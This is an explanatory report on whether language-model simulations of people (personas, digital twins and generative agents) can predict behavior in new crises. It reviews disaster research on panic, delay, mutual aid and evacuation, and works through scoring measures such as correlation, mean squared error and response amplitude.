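# Can language-model simulations of human subjects predict behavior in novel crises?

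## What a simulated human subject is and why planners want one

A simulated human subject is a large language model prompted to answer questions or choose actions as a particular person or kind of person would. Social scientists began using them in the early 2020s as cheap substitutes for survey respondents. Some emergency management researchers now want to use them for the harder task of estimating in advance what people will do in a flood, fire or epidemic.

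Planners have few other ways to learn how people will respond to an emergency. They cannot start a fire to learn which warning empties a neighborhood fastest, and a trial during a real disaster could mean giving some people worse instructions than others. Field experiments on emergencies are practically and ethically impossible, as Li, Das and Shirado observe in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), and existing observations are scarce and generalize badly. The university emergency team that worked with them usually made small improvements to last year's plan. Many teams also hold tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. These help settle who does what, but they reveal little about how thousands of people would react to one another as events unfold, a gap that Li, Shirado and colleagues describe in *WhatIf* (2026). Both methods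 rely on what the participants have already seen, which may not resemble the next disaster.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This is written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of token n given all the tokens before it. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but "bananas" is more likely after "Can you eat". A program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

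A description of a person at the start of a prompt changes the probabilities of possible continuations, and a simulated answer is a sample from those probabilities. Suppose the prompt describes a retired woman without a car, under an evacuation order, and ends with "I decided to". If the model gives "leave" a probability of 0.6 and "stay" 0.4, she will leave in about sixty of a hundred runs. The share of real women in her position who would leave may differ.

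After initial training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues documents and is called a base model. Most current models have also gone through instruction tuning, in which developers train them further on requests paired with good responses so that they do what a user asks. Researchers have to prompt the two kinds differently. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) gave the base model a line headed "Survey respondent profile" to continue, and directly instructed the chat models to act as a respondent with that profile.

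Tuning makes a model easier to direct, but it also narrows the spread of its answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told the tuned model GPT-4o to pick option A with probability 70% and option B with probability 30%. It returned A in all 200 calls, although it described the 70/30 split correctly when asked to do so in a single call. On some of their tasks, the model's internal score for the top option led the runner-up by more than 14 natural-log units, or odds of over a million to one, and no randomness setting open to users can overcome that lead. Across three families of smaller models, the average distance from the requested distribution (0 is a perfect match, 1 the worst possible) was about 0.2 for the base versions and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones.

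If seven in ten residents of some type would leave in an evacuation but the model outputs "leave" every time, the simulation puts all ten on the highway. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human responses, found that tuned models do better than base models on questions where people mostly agree but worse where people disagree widely, as they do when an evacuation order splits a town.

### Personas, digital twins and generative agents

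The simplest simulated subject needs only a persona, a short description of a person. Argyle and colleagues took participants in large US surveys, including national election studies, and turned their recorded traits (party, ideology, race, gender, income, age) into short first-person backstories. GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, then completed each one. They called the result a "silicon sample"; the plainer term is a simulated sample. A version for a hurricane might read:

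> I am a 67-year-old woman. I live alone in a rented house near the Florida coast. I do not own a car. This morning the county ordered my neighborhood to evacuate before the hurricane. After I heard the order, I decided to

The researcher repeats this with many personas, in the proportions of the real population, and counts the answers. In symbols,

P(a) = Σ P(a | b) P(b),

where a is an action, b is a backstory and the sum runs over all backstories. A survey or census supplies P(b), the share of each kind of person, and the model supplies P(a | b), the chance that such a person takes the action. Argyle and colleagues introduced the weighting because the people who write on the internet do not match the population. It corrects nothing else. If the model has the wrong probability for women without cars, no amount of accurate census data will repair it. In a crisis the probability depends on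 the event as well, so the model has to supply P(a | b, e), and for a new kind of event e there may be no human behavior on record to learn it from.

A digital twin replaces the sketch with one real person's own words. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The script came from the American Voices Project, a national interview study, and ran from childhood and work to views on race and policing. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. To query a twin, the researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt together with up to four questions and asked the model to predict the person's answers. The paper's 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5 for this. Adapted to a flood, the prompt would run roughly as follows:

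> Below is an interview with a real person. [The full transcript appears here.] Predict how this person would answer the question below, using only what you can infer from the interview. "If officials told you to leave home because of a flood, what would you do?" Options: leave at once; wait and see; stay.

The interview makes twins more accurate. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, twins matched 69.4% of their human counterparts' answers, against 60.4% for personas based only on demographics. Park and colleagues explain that the model can answer correctly either because the transcript already contains the answer or because the model infers it. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. By their count, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey item in ten and enough information to infer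 the answer to about four in ten.

A flood question would probably fare worse on both counts, because most life stories don't include a flood. The team had also cut parts of the original script to fit two hours, including questions about how daily life changed during COVID-19. The cut was reasonable for a study of general attitudes, but it means a transcript can describe a person in detail and still include very little about how they behave in danger.

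Personas and twins answer a question and stop, whereas a disaster unfolds over hours or weeks and people watch what their neighbors do. Generative agents are the attempt to capture this. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, all run by a version of ChatGPT. Each character began as one paragraph. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The program splits the paragraph into separate memories and then repeats a cycle:

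1. It writes down whatever happens near the character, one sentence per event, in a log called the memory stream.
2. When the character has to act, it scores every memory for recency, importance and relevance. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 with each simulated hour since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model itself rates importance from 1 to 10. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation.
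3. It rescales the three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them, and pastes the top memories into the prompt.
4. The model's output becomes the character's next action, and the action becomes a new memory.

Two or three times a simulated day the model also condenses recent memories into general statements, called reflections, and it drafts and revises a plan for each day. In a wildfire version, one prompt in the cycle might look like this:

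> It is 4:10 p.m. Rosa Vega, a school nurse, is cooking at home when she sees smoke over the ridge. She had planned to cook until 5 p.m. She remembers that a fallen tree blocked the north road yesterday, and that her mother lives nearby and does not drive. What does Rosa do next, and whom does she talk to?

Park and colleagues demonstrated their simulated town, Smallville, with a party. They gave one character the intention to hold it, invitations spread through conversations, and five characters turned up on Valentine's Day. When a user set a character's stove to "burning", her next action was to turn it off. The researchers tested throughout for believability and did not compare Smallville with the records of any real town. A simulated evacuation can look believable even if it sends people down roads that real evacuees would not take. Simulations have since grown much larger, and *Agentic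 Large Language Models* (2026) surveys societies of up to a million agents.

### Who proposes simulated people, and for what

The most direct proposals are for emergency planning. WhatIf, a system by Li, Shirado and colleagues, simulates 12,278 people at an outdoor graduation ceremony. A language model picks each agent's destination and gives a reason, and a conventional program moves the agents. To keep the system fast, the designers left out the long-term memory used in Smallville and made it call the model only when something around an agent changes. A planner can add a fire or a gunman or reword an announcement, then see how the simulated crowd responds. Five preparedness professionals tried it on three evacuation scenarios.

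Other groups aim at similar users. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) offers simulated evacuees, based on personas, for designing alarms, allocating emergency resources and studying worst cases. Sultimov, Mozikov and colleagues (2026), in *RESPOND*, couple a flood forecast to simulated residents who react to alerts, road closures and rising water. Yang, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *Large Language Model–Enhanced Agent-Based Modeling for Intelligent Crowd Evacuation under Disaster Scenarios*, want to compare evacuation strategies under different hazards.

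Li and colleagues describe WhatIf as a place for planners to reason together and distinguish it from an offline tool for prediction. This seems an accurate account of how the five professionals used it. But a planner who moves an exit because the simulated crowd jammed there is still acting on a prediction about real crowds.

Governments and companies have started with milder problems. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has a tool called Echo that tests official messages on AI personas before citizens see them. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, illustrates the need for Echo with a British stay-at-home poster from January 2021. The poster showed women teaching, cleaning and minding children while the only man sat on a sofa, and the public read it as a statement about gender roles.

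*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) forecasts how riders will respond to a planned metro closure lasting months. When the model starts from a standard transport estimate, it predicts that 11.8% of affected riders will change their behavior. Without that estimate, it predicts 45%, and the answers barely depend on the length of the delay. Imam, whose company develops the simulation platform, fixed the forecast in advance so that it can be scored once the closure happens.

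Academic advocates of simulation include Anthis, Liu and colleagues, who wrote *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). In their interview study, Park, Zou and colleagues also list sudden shocks and policy design among the uses of simulation. Several of them have founded companies that sell simulations of people. Official interest in the United States appears weaker. StateScoop reports that in May 2026 the council reviewing the Federal Emergency Management Agency recommended predictive analytics, computer vision, mapping and automated data processing. Simulated people are not among the tools it lists.

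Few proposals appear to be framed as AI safety or societal resilience. Among the nearest examples, MatrAIx's *Simulate Before Reality* advertises simulated users for testing chatbot products, with safety as one of several qualities to check. Fortune (2026) described a simulated town with more than 40 locations and live news, but its agents were AI models and did not stand in for human residents.

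### Four kinds of novelty

A crisis is novel for a simulation when it differs from the events in the model's training text and in any human data used to build the simulation. The first COVID-19 lockdowns had no close parallel in training text that ended in 2018, but the training text of current models covers them extensively. An event can also be new in several respects, and it helps to consider each separately.

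The mildest case of novelty is a new date, such as another hurricane on the same coast after the model's training text ends (its training cutoff). Testing on later events guards against leakage, where the training data already contains the result the model is supposed to predict. But such a test may be easy in other respects. Imam scored the European model on survey results collected after its base model came out, but 85% of the rows repeated a question from earlier survey rounds. Carrying forward each group's last known gap from the national figure was more accurate than using the model.

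A crisis can involve a familiar hazard but a new place or population, as when a simulation fitted to Californian wildfire evacuees has to predict what Greek villagers will do. Anthis, who supports the method, says in Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025) that language models may fail on new populations and large-group behavior. Anthis suggests that a fix may require a general theory of how the models work, which nobody has.

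A new hazard changes the danger but not the people or the place. A coastal town may have decades of hurricane records and no experience of a chemical leak. Some behavior might carry over, such as phoning relatives. But the right action can be the opposite, because a hurricane order usually means leaving, while a chemical leak may require people to stay indoors with the windows shut. A model that has learned from hurricanes that people leave after a warning would be wrong, and testing it on more hurricanes could not reveal the error.

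The last type of event has no analogue, meaning that no past disaster offers a usable pattern. A months-long blackout across a whole continent would come close. Planners call the general condition deep uncertainty, which Li, Shirado and colleagues define as a situation in which nobody can reliably specify the outcomes, the causes or even the relevant variables in advance. Researchers cannot score a simulation of such an event beforehand because no human record exists to compare it with. They instead use substitutes, such as a real event the model has never read about or an invented one that they present to both people and models.

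## What people are documented to do in disasters

Disaster victims seldom panic, freeze or loot, though the public expects them to, according to *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993). The paper draws on work from about three dozen countries and on more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center, which Quarantelli co-founded. Much of the evidence on how people behave in disasters comes from the center, which is now at the University of Delaware and has run field studies of natural and technological disasters since 1963.

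### Panic flight is rare

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) distinguishes two meanings of "panic." Some writers use the word for extreme fear, and fear is normal for anyone in danger. Others use it for flight in which people drop even the strongest social rules, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. Such flight is rare, usually involves a handful of people and ends quickly.

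The sociologist Norris Johnson looked for panic in the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. Clarke (2002) retells the case in *Panic*. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room when staff told them to leave. A few tried the front exit, met smoke and came back. The others lined up calmly at two side exits. Once fire entered the room, some people screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack those in front of them or overpower weaker guests. Clarke thinks more guests would have survived if they had felt the urgency sooner. A simulation in which the guests stampede at the first announcement would therefore get both the behavior and the cause of the deaths wrong.

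Panic flight requires an unusual combination of circumstances. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually flee in panic only when they fear immediate entrapment in a confined space, see the escape routes closing, believe that only flight can save them, and have nobody to help them. When escape is plainly impossible, as in a sunken submarine, people tend not to panic.

Two radio broadcasts about invented crises come close to being experiments. One, in the United States, reported an invasion from Mars. According to figures Quarantelli cites, only 12% of its audience believed the story at all, and the famous accounts of Americans fleeing came from newspapers, not the survey of listeners. A Swedish station later broadcast fictitious news of a nuclear accident. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic, but a systematic survey found that under 10% of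 the audience had believed the broadcast, under 1% had reacted in any way, and nobody had fled. Language models are trained on text that includes such false reports, so their training data probably describes far more panic than took place.

Officials often share the expectation that people will panic. Before the year 2000, when many people feared that date errors would crash computers, the head of the US government's preparations came to worry more about public overreaction than about the computers. During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, utility representatives hid how serious the accident was to limit panic. Clarke gives both examples but does not count how many officials think this way, so the evidence for the pattern comes from individual cases.

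The evidence that panic is rare comes more from long fieldwork than from statistics. Clarke concedes that nobody has made a full survey of disasters, and quotes Quarantelli's remark that nearly 700 field studies had produced only "a very few marginal instances". The number of cases also depends on how panic is defined. Clarke does not count people who ran from the collapsing World Trade Center, because their fear was not excessive, but someone who calls any frightened, running crowd a panic will find more examples. Researchers have not settled the matter, and *Can We Agree on Panic?* (Aguirre, 2025) reexamines the evacuation studies. It seems safer to score a simulation on observable behavior, such as who runs, shoves, lines up or turns back to help, than on whether its agents "panic".

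### People check, wait and gather

Delaying is a more common problem than fleeing. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, by Averill, Mileti and colleagues, reports on an investigation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of the World Trade Center evacuation on September 11, 2001. They interviewed 803 survivors by telephone and 225 face to face. After the first plane hit the north tower, the median time before people started to leave was 3 minutes on floors up to the 76th and 5 minutes on floors 77 to 91, closest to the impact.

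The people who faced the strongest signs of danger started to leave later. In NIST's statistical model, the best predictors of the delay were which floor people were on, whether they met smoke or damage, and whether they looked for more information about what had happened. Disaster researchers call this search for information milling. People who met smoke or broken walls may have had more to find out before they chose a way down.

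Occupants of the World Trade Center's south tower had 16 minutes between the two attacks on September 11, 2001. Around 9:00 a.m. an announcement told them to go back to their offices, and within a minute of the second impact another told them to evacuate if conditions on their floor warranted it. More than 90% of the tower's survivors had started to leave before the plane struck. Simulated occupants who always obeyed the most recent official instruction would have gone back to their offices after the first announcement.

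People also use the time to gather family and friends. Quarantelli found that survivors who seem to be running about are usually searching for relatives and friends. Lindell and Perry report in *The Protective Action Decision Model* (2012) that when a disaster comes on quickly and a family is apart, its members are unlikely to evacuate until they reunite or agree on a place to meet. People who think they have extra time also use it to protect their property. Bosa's *Disaster evacuations can take much longer than people expect* describes a typical response to a wildfire alert, in which people look for documents, children's medicines and a reluctant cat while their neighbors load their cars.

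### Strangers help one another

On July 7, 2005, bombs exploded on three London Underground trains and a bus. John Drury and other psychologists later gathered dozens of survivors' accounts. The passengers were commuters who did not know each other, and they waited more than 15 minutes for professional responders. In *20 years since the London bombings*, Drury (2025) recalls that the passengers shared water, lifted the injured, tied tourniquets, worked together to remove train doors and filed out in an orderly way.

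Drury's explanation is that shared danger turned strangers into a psychological group, with a sense of "we-ness" that made them help. Official guidance in Britain had assumed that this kind of resilience depends on existing relationships. If Drury is right, simulations built on personas have a problem. The loyalty forms only after the explosion, so a list of a commuter's traits and opinions cannot include it, and the simulation has to produce it from the situation.

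The same pattern appears outside London. According to Quarantelli, survivors typically make over 90% of the rescues in a disaster. Mawson (2005) found that mutual aid is common and tends to predominate. After a jet crashed and burned in Arkansas in 1999, one man held back while a flight attendant and six to eight others climbed out through a hole in the fuselage, according to the official testimony that Clarke read. People do have an order of preference, though, and at the Supper Club they helped friends and family first.

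### Who leaves and who stays

Before Hurricane Irma hit Florida in September 2017, officials ordered more than six million people to leave. Darzi, Frias-Martinez and colleagues (2021) tracked the phones of 807,623 Floridians in *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data*. They inferred each person's home from nighttime locations in August and used a distance of one mile from home as the threshold for evacuation. In mandatory zones, 57.9% of people left, compared with 33.7% under voluntary orders and nearly the same share, 33.0%, in areas with no order. Planners call leaving without an order shadow evacuation, and it can block roads for people in more danger.

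To find out what separates leavers from stayers, Huang (2014), in *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, pooled 35 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of hypothetical ones. For each possible influence Huang averaged the correlations with leaving, weighting each study by its sample size:

r̄ = Σ nᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢ

where rᵢ is the correlation in study i and nᵢ is the number of people in it. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. As an illustration, suppose half of all households receive a warning and half of all households leave. A correlation of 0.36 then means that 68% of the warned households leave and 32% of the others.

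| Influence on leaving | Real hurricanes | Hypothetical hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Seeing neighbors or other peers leave | 0.32 | not studied |
| Living in a risk area | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Expecting wind damage | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Intensity of the storm | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Past hurricane experience | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Income | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Age | −0.01 | 0.00 |

*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016), the published version of the review, covers 38 studies of real responses and adds living in a mobile home to the consistent predictors.

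Age and income, the traits researchers most readily put into a persona, barely predict who evacuates. Evacuation depends mostly on where the house stands, what officials have told the household and what the neighbors are doing. A simulation that carefully varies its personas but gives them all the same vague description of the storm therefore leaves out the details that matter most. Simple averages could, however, hide effects that appear only above some threshold or in combination with other conditions. *Predicting Hurricane Evacuation Decisions with Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sun, Huang and Zhao, 2023) allowed for such effects in data from Katrina and Rita and fitted the decisions better than earlier linear models had.

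Past experience has almost no average effect on whether people leave, because results differ between studies. Of 17 studies, four found that it made people more likely to leave, one found that it made them less likely, and 12 found no reliable effect. Living through a hurricane can make some people fear the next one and convince others that their house will withstand it.

People imagining a hurricane give its strength much more weight than people facing one, and they give official warnings less weight. Part of this difference may come from the study designs, since households in one real hurricane all face much the same storm, and only two hypothetical studies measured intensity. The difference still matters for simulation because most simulated subjects also answer a question about an imagined event, so a simulation could match human answers to that question perfectly and be wrong about what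 those people would do in a real one.

Even the influence of official warnings, the strongest factor, varies between storms. The correlation ranged from about zero in one study to 0.64 in another, so a planner cannot simply assume that the figure from the last hurricane will apply to the next.

### One household's decision, stage by stage

Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry used research of this kind to build the Protective Action Decision Model, which sets out the steps between a warning and an action. In an invented example, a hurricane is approaching and Luis Ortiz is at home near the shore with his small son. His wife Ana is at work across town with their only car, and their daughter is at school.

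Before Luis can decide anything, he has to receive the county's evacuation message, pay attention to it and understand it. Any of these steps can fail. In Saragosa, Texas, residents who listened to Spanish-language radio stations missed tornado warnings broadcast on an English-language one. The message then brings to mind what Luis already believes about the storm, the possible ways to protect his family, and the people giving advice, including whether he trusts them. He works through five questions with those beliefs in mind.

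1. Risk identification: is the threat real? The sky is clear, but a neighbor is packing a car.
2. Risk assessment: does the family need to protect itself? Luis remembers water in the street after a smaller storm and decides that it does.
3. Protective action search: what could they do? They could drive to Ana's sister inland, go to a public shelter or move upstairs.
4. Protective action assessment: which option is best? Luis chooses the sister's house. He now has a plan, which at a minimum means a destination, a route and a means of transport.
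5. Protective action implementation: do they have to go now? Forecasters expect the storm at night, so he puts up the shutters first.

Whenever Luis cannot answer a question with a clear yes or no, he looks for information. He asks himself what he needs to know, where he could learn it and whether he needs it immediately, then tries the television, the county's busy phone line and the neighbor. He then uses what he learns to reconsider the earlier questions. Lindell and Perry warn that an ambiguous message can keep people in this loop until it is too late to leave.

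People who decide to evacuate do not always leave. Ana has the car and somebody has to fetch their daughter from school, so the family may intend to go and still be at home when the storm arrives. Asking a simulated Luis "Would you evacuate?" measures only his intention, unless the researcher has included obstacles like the car and the school in the prompt.

Few people go through every step in order, and a highly trusted official may get people to leave at once without any explanation. Lindell and Perry also admit that what motivates people to protect themselves is still not entirely clear. Their model lists what goes into a decision but supplies no probabilities. A researcher can write its stages into a prompt as a sensible checklist, but the weight given to each item still has to come from another source.

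Protection Motivation Theory is simpler and grew out of research on health warnings. In this theory, people act when they judge a threat to be serious and likely to affect them, and also believe they can cope with it. Coping depends on believing that an action works (response efficacy) and that one can carry it out (self-efficacy). PreventionWeb's *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* describes a survey about a hypothetical hurricane. The best predictors of an intention to leave were the belief that evacuating reduces harm (response efficacy) and the expectation of getting hurt at home (perceived threat).

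In Protection Motivation Theory, difficulty is a matter of Luis's confidence in himself, while in Lindell and Perry's model it is a property of the action, which takes a car, money and time. The second version is often more useful to planners because a county can make the action easier, for example by sending a bus.

### Crushes, shortages and looting

Crowds do sometimes kill people. In Cincinnati in 1979, about 8,000 fans were waiting for a concert by The Who when the doors opened and some 25 of them fell. Witnesses described people forming a human cordon around the fallen, but the pressure from behind was too strong and 11 died. Clarke blames the building and the organizers, because the fans at the back did not know what was happening in front. That seems right for Cincinnati, but it is a less complete account of the 2001 stadium disaster in Ghana, where police fired tear gas into a crowd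 of about 30,000 behind locked exits and 130 people died. The tear gas and locked exits explain why people fled and could not get out, but flight was still part of what happened. Clarke accepts that soccer stampedes occur and that there was some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm in the Second World War. A simulation that records only what each person intends would miss the Cincinnati deaths, because nobody there intended to crush anyone.

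Panic flight is rare in disasters, but that is no reason to expect panic buying to be rare too. Shoppers in many countries emptied shelves of toilet paper in early 2020. A household that buys an extra pack because stocks look low is acting reasonably, but thousands of households doing so create the shortage they feared.

Quarantelli reports that actual looting is very rare in disasters, that outsiders commit it, and that crime almost always falls afterward. But he limits most of these findings to community disasters, which suddenly disrupt life in one urban area, and he regards catastrophes that reach far beyond one community as a different kind of event. Looting was widespread in the New York blackout of 1977, which destroyed no homes and did not begin with a natural disaster. Applying the findings about crime and mutual help to a months-long blackout across a continent is an extrapolation,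 for human experts as much as for language models.

### Gaps in the human record

Most of this evidence comes from survivors who agreed to be interviewed. NIST could not interview people who followed the 9:00 announcement back upstairs and died, so the figure of 90% for early departures from the south tower is too high for the occupants as a whole. NIST estimates that about 8,540 people were in the tower and 630 of them died. Even if none of the dead had started to leave, early leavers would still make up roughly 83% of everyone inside. Few disasters allow that calculation. After the 2009 bushfires in Victoria, Australia, two-thirds of survivors said they had carried out an existing plan, while most of the dead had not followed one or could not, according to research that Bosa cites. A simulation fitted only to those survivors would make the population look better prepared than it was.

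Published accounts are also selective, because journalists look for striking stories. NIST analyzed 745 such accounts from 435 World Trade Center survivors, but used them as background for designing its own interviews. Memory is a further problem, because most researchers question people after the event, when they know how it turned out. Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, avoided some of this by surveying more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma made landfall and again four to six weeks later. Some people's view of their own risk did not match the agencies' view of which areas were most dangerous. A prompt that tells a persona "you live in a high-risk zone" would give it knowledge that those people did not have.

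Phone records do not depend on memory, but they overrepresent younger and richer people and do not show why people left or stayed. Darzi and colleagues use a one-mile rule, so they would also count a family in a shelter half a mile from home as having stayed.

The research is also narrow. *Evacuation from Natural Disasters* (Thompson, Garfin and Silver, 2017) found few studies that began following people before a disaster, and few that compared what people expected to do with what they did. Of the 83 articles it reviewed, 71 came from the United States and most concerned hurricanes or cyclones (Evidence Aid, *Predictors for evacuation prior to disasters caused by natural hazards*, 2024). A simulation that fits this literature therefore mainly reflects how Americans respond to hurricanes.

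### Eight patterns to test

A researcher can turn the recurring findings into tests. Their direction is better established than their size, which depends on the event.

1. Panic flight is rare. Most simulated people should walk, wait in line or help even when they are afraid. Any desperate flight should occur mainly in confined spaces where exits are closing and nobody can help.
2. People check before they act. Departures should come later when messages conflict or leave questions open.
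3. Families gather first. A household with someone missing should leave later than the same household together, and one that thinks it has time should use some of it to pack.
4. Strangers help one another. Help should appear between people with no earlier ties, and before any responders arrive.
5. Orders change behavior without settling it. Some people under a mandatory order should stay and some outside the zone should go. In Irma about 58% left inside the mandatory zones and 33% where there was no order.
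6. Warnings and neighbors count for more than demographics. Telling a simulated resident that the neighbors have left should change the answer more than altering the resident's age or income.
7. Past experience has no fixed direction. It should push some people to leave and others to stay, with little effect on average.
8. Officials expect too much panic. A simulated official should predict more of it than the simulated residents show, although the human evidence for this is a set of cases and not a measured rate.

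## How a simulated crisis response is scored against the real one

To score a simulated response, a researcher needs a record of what real people did in the same event and more than one measure of how far the simulation is from it. A simulation can get the average response right and still be wrong about who evacuates, when they leave and how much anyone's behavior changed.

### What each comparison misses

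Suppose real and simulated residents both leave an average of six hours after a warning. If the real departures are spread over twelve hours but every simulated resident leaves at hour six, the simulation predicts a traffic jam that will not happen. Most of the studies Wu and colleagues reviewed that check for this fault found less variation in simulated responses than in human populations, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

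Averages also hide errors about groups, because an error in one group can cancel an error in another. Take a town with 1,000 residents who own cars and 1,000 who do not:

| Residents who leave | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Car owners | 600 | 800 |
| People without cars | 400 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The total is exact, but both group figures are off by 20 percentage points. If everyone without a car needs a bus seat, a county that relies on the simulation will provide half the seats it needs.

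The survey firm Verasight found errors of this kind in its own earlier tests, which Morris and Leff (2026) describe in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. On common political questions, simulated samples came within four percentage points of the human totals, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a financial interest in finding that simulated samples perform badly.

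Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) also found distorted differences between groups in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They measured how much of the variation in answers group membership explains, using η² (eta squared), the variation between groups divided by the total variation. η² is 0 if group membership doesn't help predict answers and 1 if it fully determines them. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. A simulation with the same fault could exaggerate how much evacuation depends on age or party, and neither the town's total nor its average would reveal the error.

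A simulated sample can match the real percentages for every question and still contain people whose answers contradict each other. Suppose 30% of a town's residents have no car and 60% plan to evacuate in their own car. A program that draws the two answers independently gets both percentages right, but 18% of its simulated residents plan to drive a car they do not have.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, used a program like this as a baseline. The program scored 0.994 on an existing test of correlations, almost the same as the 0.995 that two halves of the human sample scored against each other. That test compares patterns across demographic groups, so shuffling answers among people in the same group doesn't change the score.

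An alternative score measures the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one. It takes the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on the people the simulation covers worst, and divides it by the same figure for real respondents compared with each other. A score of 1 means the simulation is as good as another human sample, and higher scores are worse. On questions from the World Values Survey, a program that answered each question independently scored 1.16, and six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. The program had an advantage because its answer percentages were fitted to the same people. With longer answer histories or stronger models, some simulations matched or slightly beat the program, but none matched a statistical model that also captured links between pairs of questions.

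The order of events is also worth checking. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes sequences of life events among the patterns it compares. In an evacuation, a simulation might have the right shares of parents collecting their children and leaving town, but have them leave town before collecting their children.

Predicting individual choices is harder still, and the percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of success. If 90% of households stay, a forecast that everyone stays is right for 90% of them but identifies none that leave. The Matthews correlation, a score for yes-or-no predictions, is set to zero for such a forecast.

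Chen and colleagues compared four language models with a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models were right 17% to 25% of the time when they had to give a single answer. When the same models gave probabilities for the American questions instead, most of them came very close to the overall distribution of human answers.

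### A forecast that copies the normal day

Planners mostly want to know how behavior will change, and a high score can conceal a complete failure to predict that. Suppose a survey records the share of people at home in four time slots:

| | Night | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day (n) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Crisis day (c) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A forecast f simply copies the normal day. Four measures give very different impressions of it.

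**Correlation** measures whether two series rise and fall together:

r = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²]

Here i is a time slot and a bar marks an average. The averages are 0.6 for the forecast and 0.725 for the crisis day. The top of the fraction is 0.0525 + 0.0675 + 0.025 + 0.035 = 0.18, and the bottom is √(0.26 × 0.1275), or about 0.182. The correlation is therefore about 0.99, where 1 is perfect. It is this high because most people are home at night and out in the morning on both days.

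**Mean squared error** averages the squared misses over the k slots:

MSE = (1/k) Σ(fᵢ − cᵢ)² = (0² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.0225

The mean squared error looks tiny partly because squaring shrinks numbers below 1. Its square root is 0.15, a typical miss of 15 percentage points. Some studies instead report mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the misses without squaring them. Here it is 0.125.

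**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares two whole distributions, P and Q, by measuring how far each is from their midpoint M:

JSD = ½ Σ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ log₂(qⱼ/mⱼ), with mⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2

The sum runs over the possible outcomes j, here "home" and "away". The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. In the morning slot, P is (0.3, 0.7), Q is (0.5, 0.5) and M is (0.4, 0.6), so the result is 0.030. The average over all four slots is 0.018, again close to perfect. Some papers report the square root under the same abbreviation, which would make the morning result 0.17 instead of 0.030.

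**Response amplitude** is the average size of the change from normal to crisis:

A = (1/k) Σ|cᵢ − nᵢ| = (0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.125

In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) use this measure for a heatwave. They compute the simulation's amplitude from its own normal and crisis days, then divide it by the human amplitude to get the share of the response that the simulation captured. The copied forecast has an amplitude of 0, so it captures 0% of the response despite its correlation of 0.99.

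Amplitude has a weakness of its own, which two more forecasts bring out. Both start from the real normal day.

| Forecast | Shares at home | Correlation | MSE | Mean JSD | Amplitude captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the normal day | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.0225 | 0.018 | 0% |
| More people stay home | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.0050 | 0.004 | 100% |
| Fewer people stay home | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.0900 | 0.080 | 100% |

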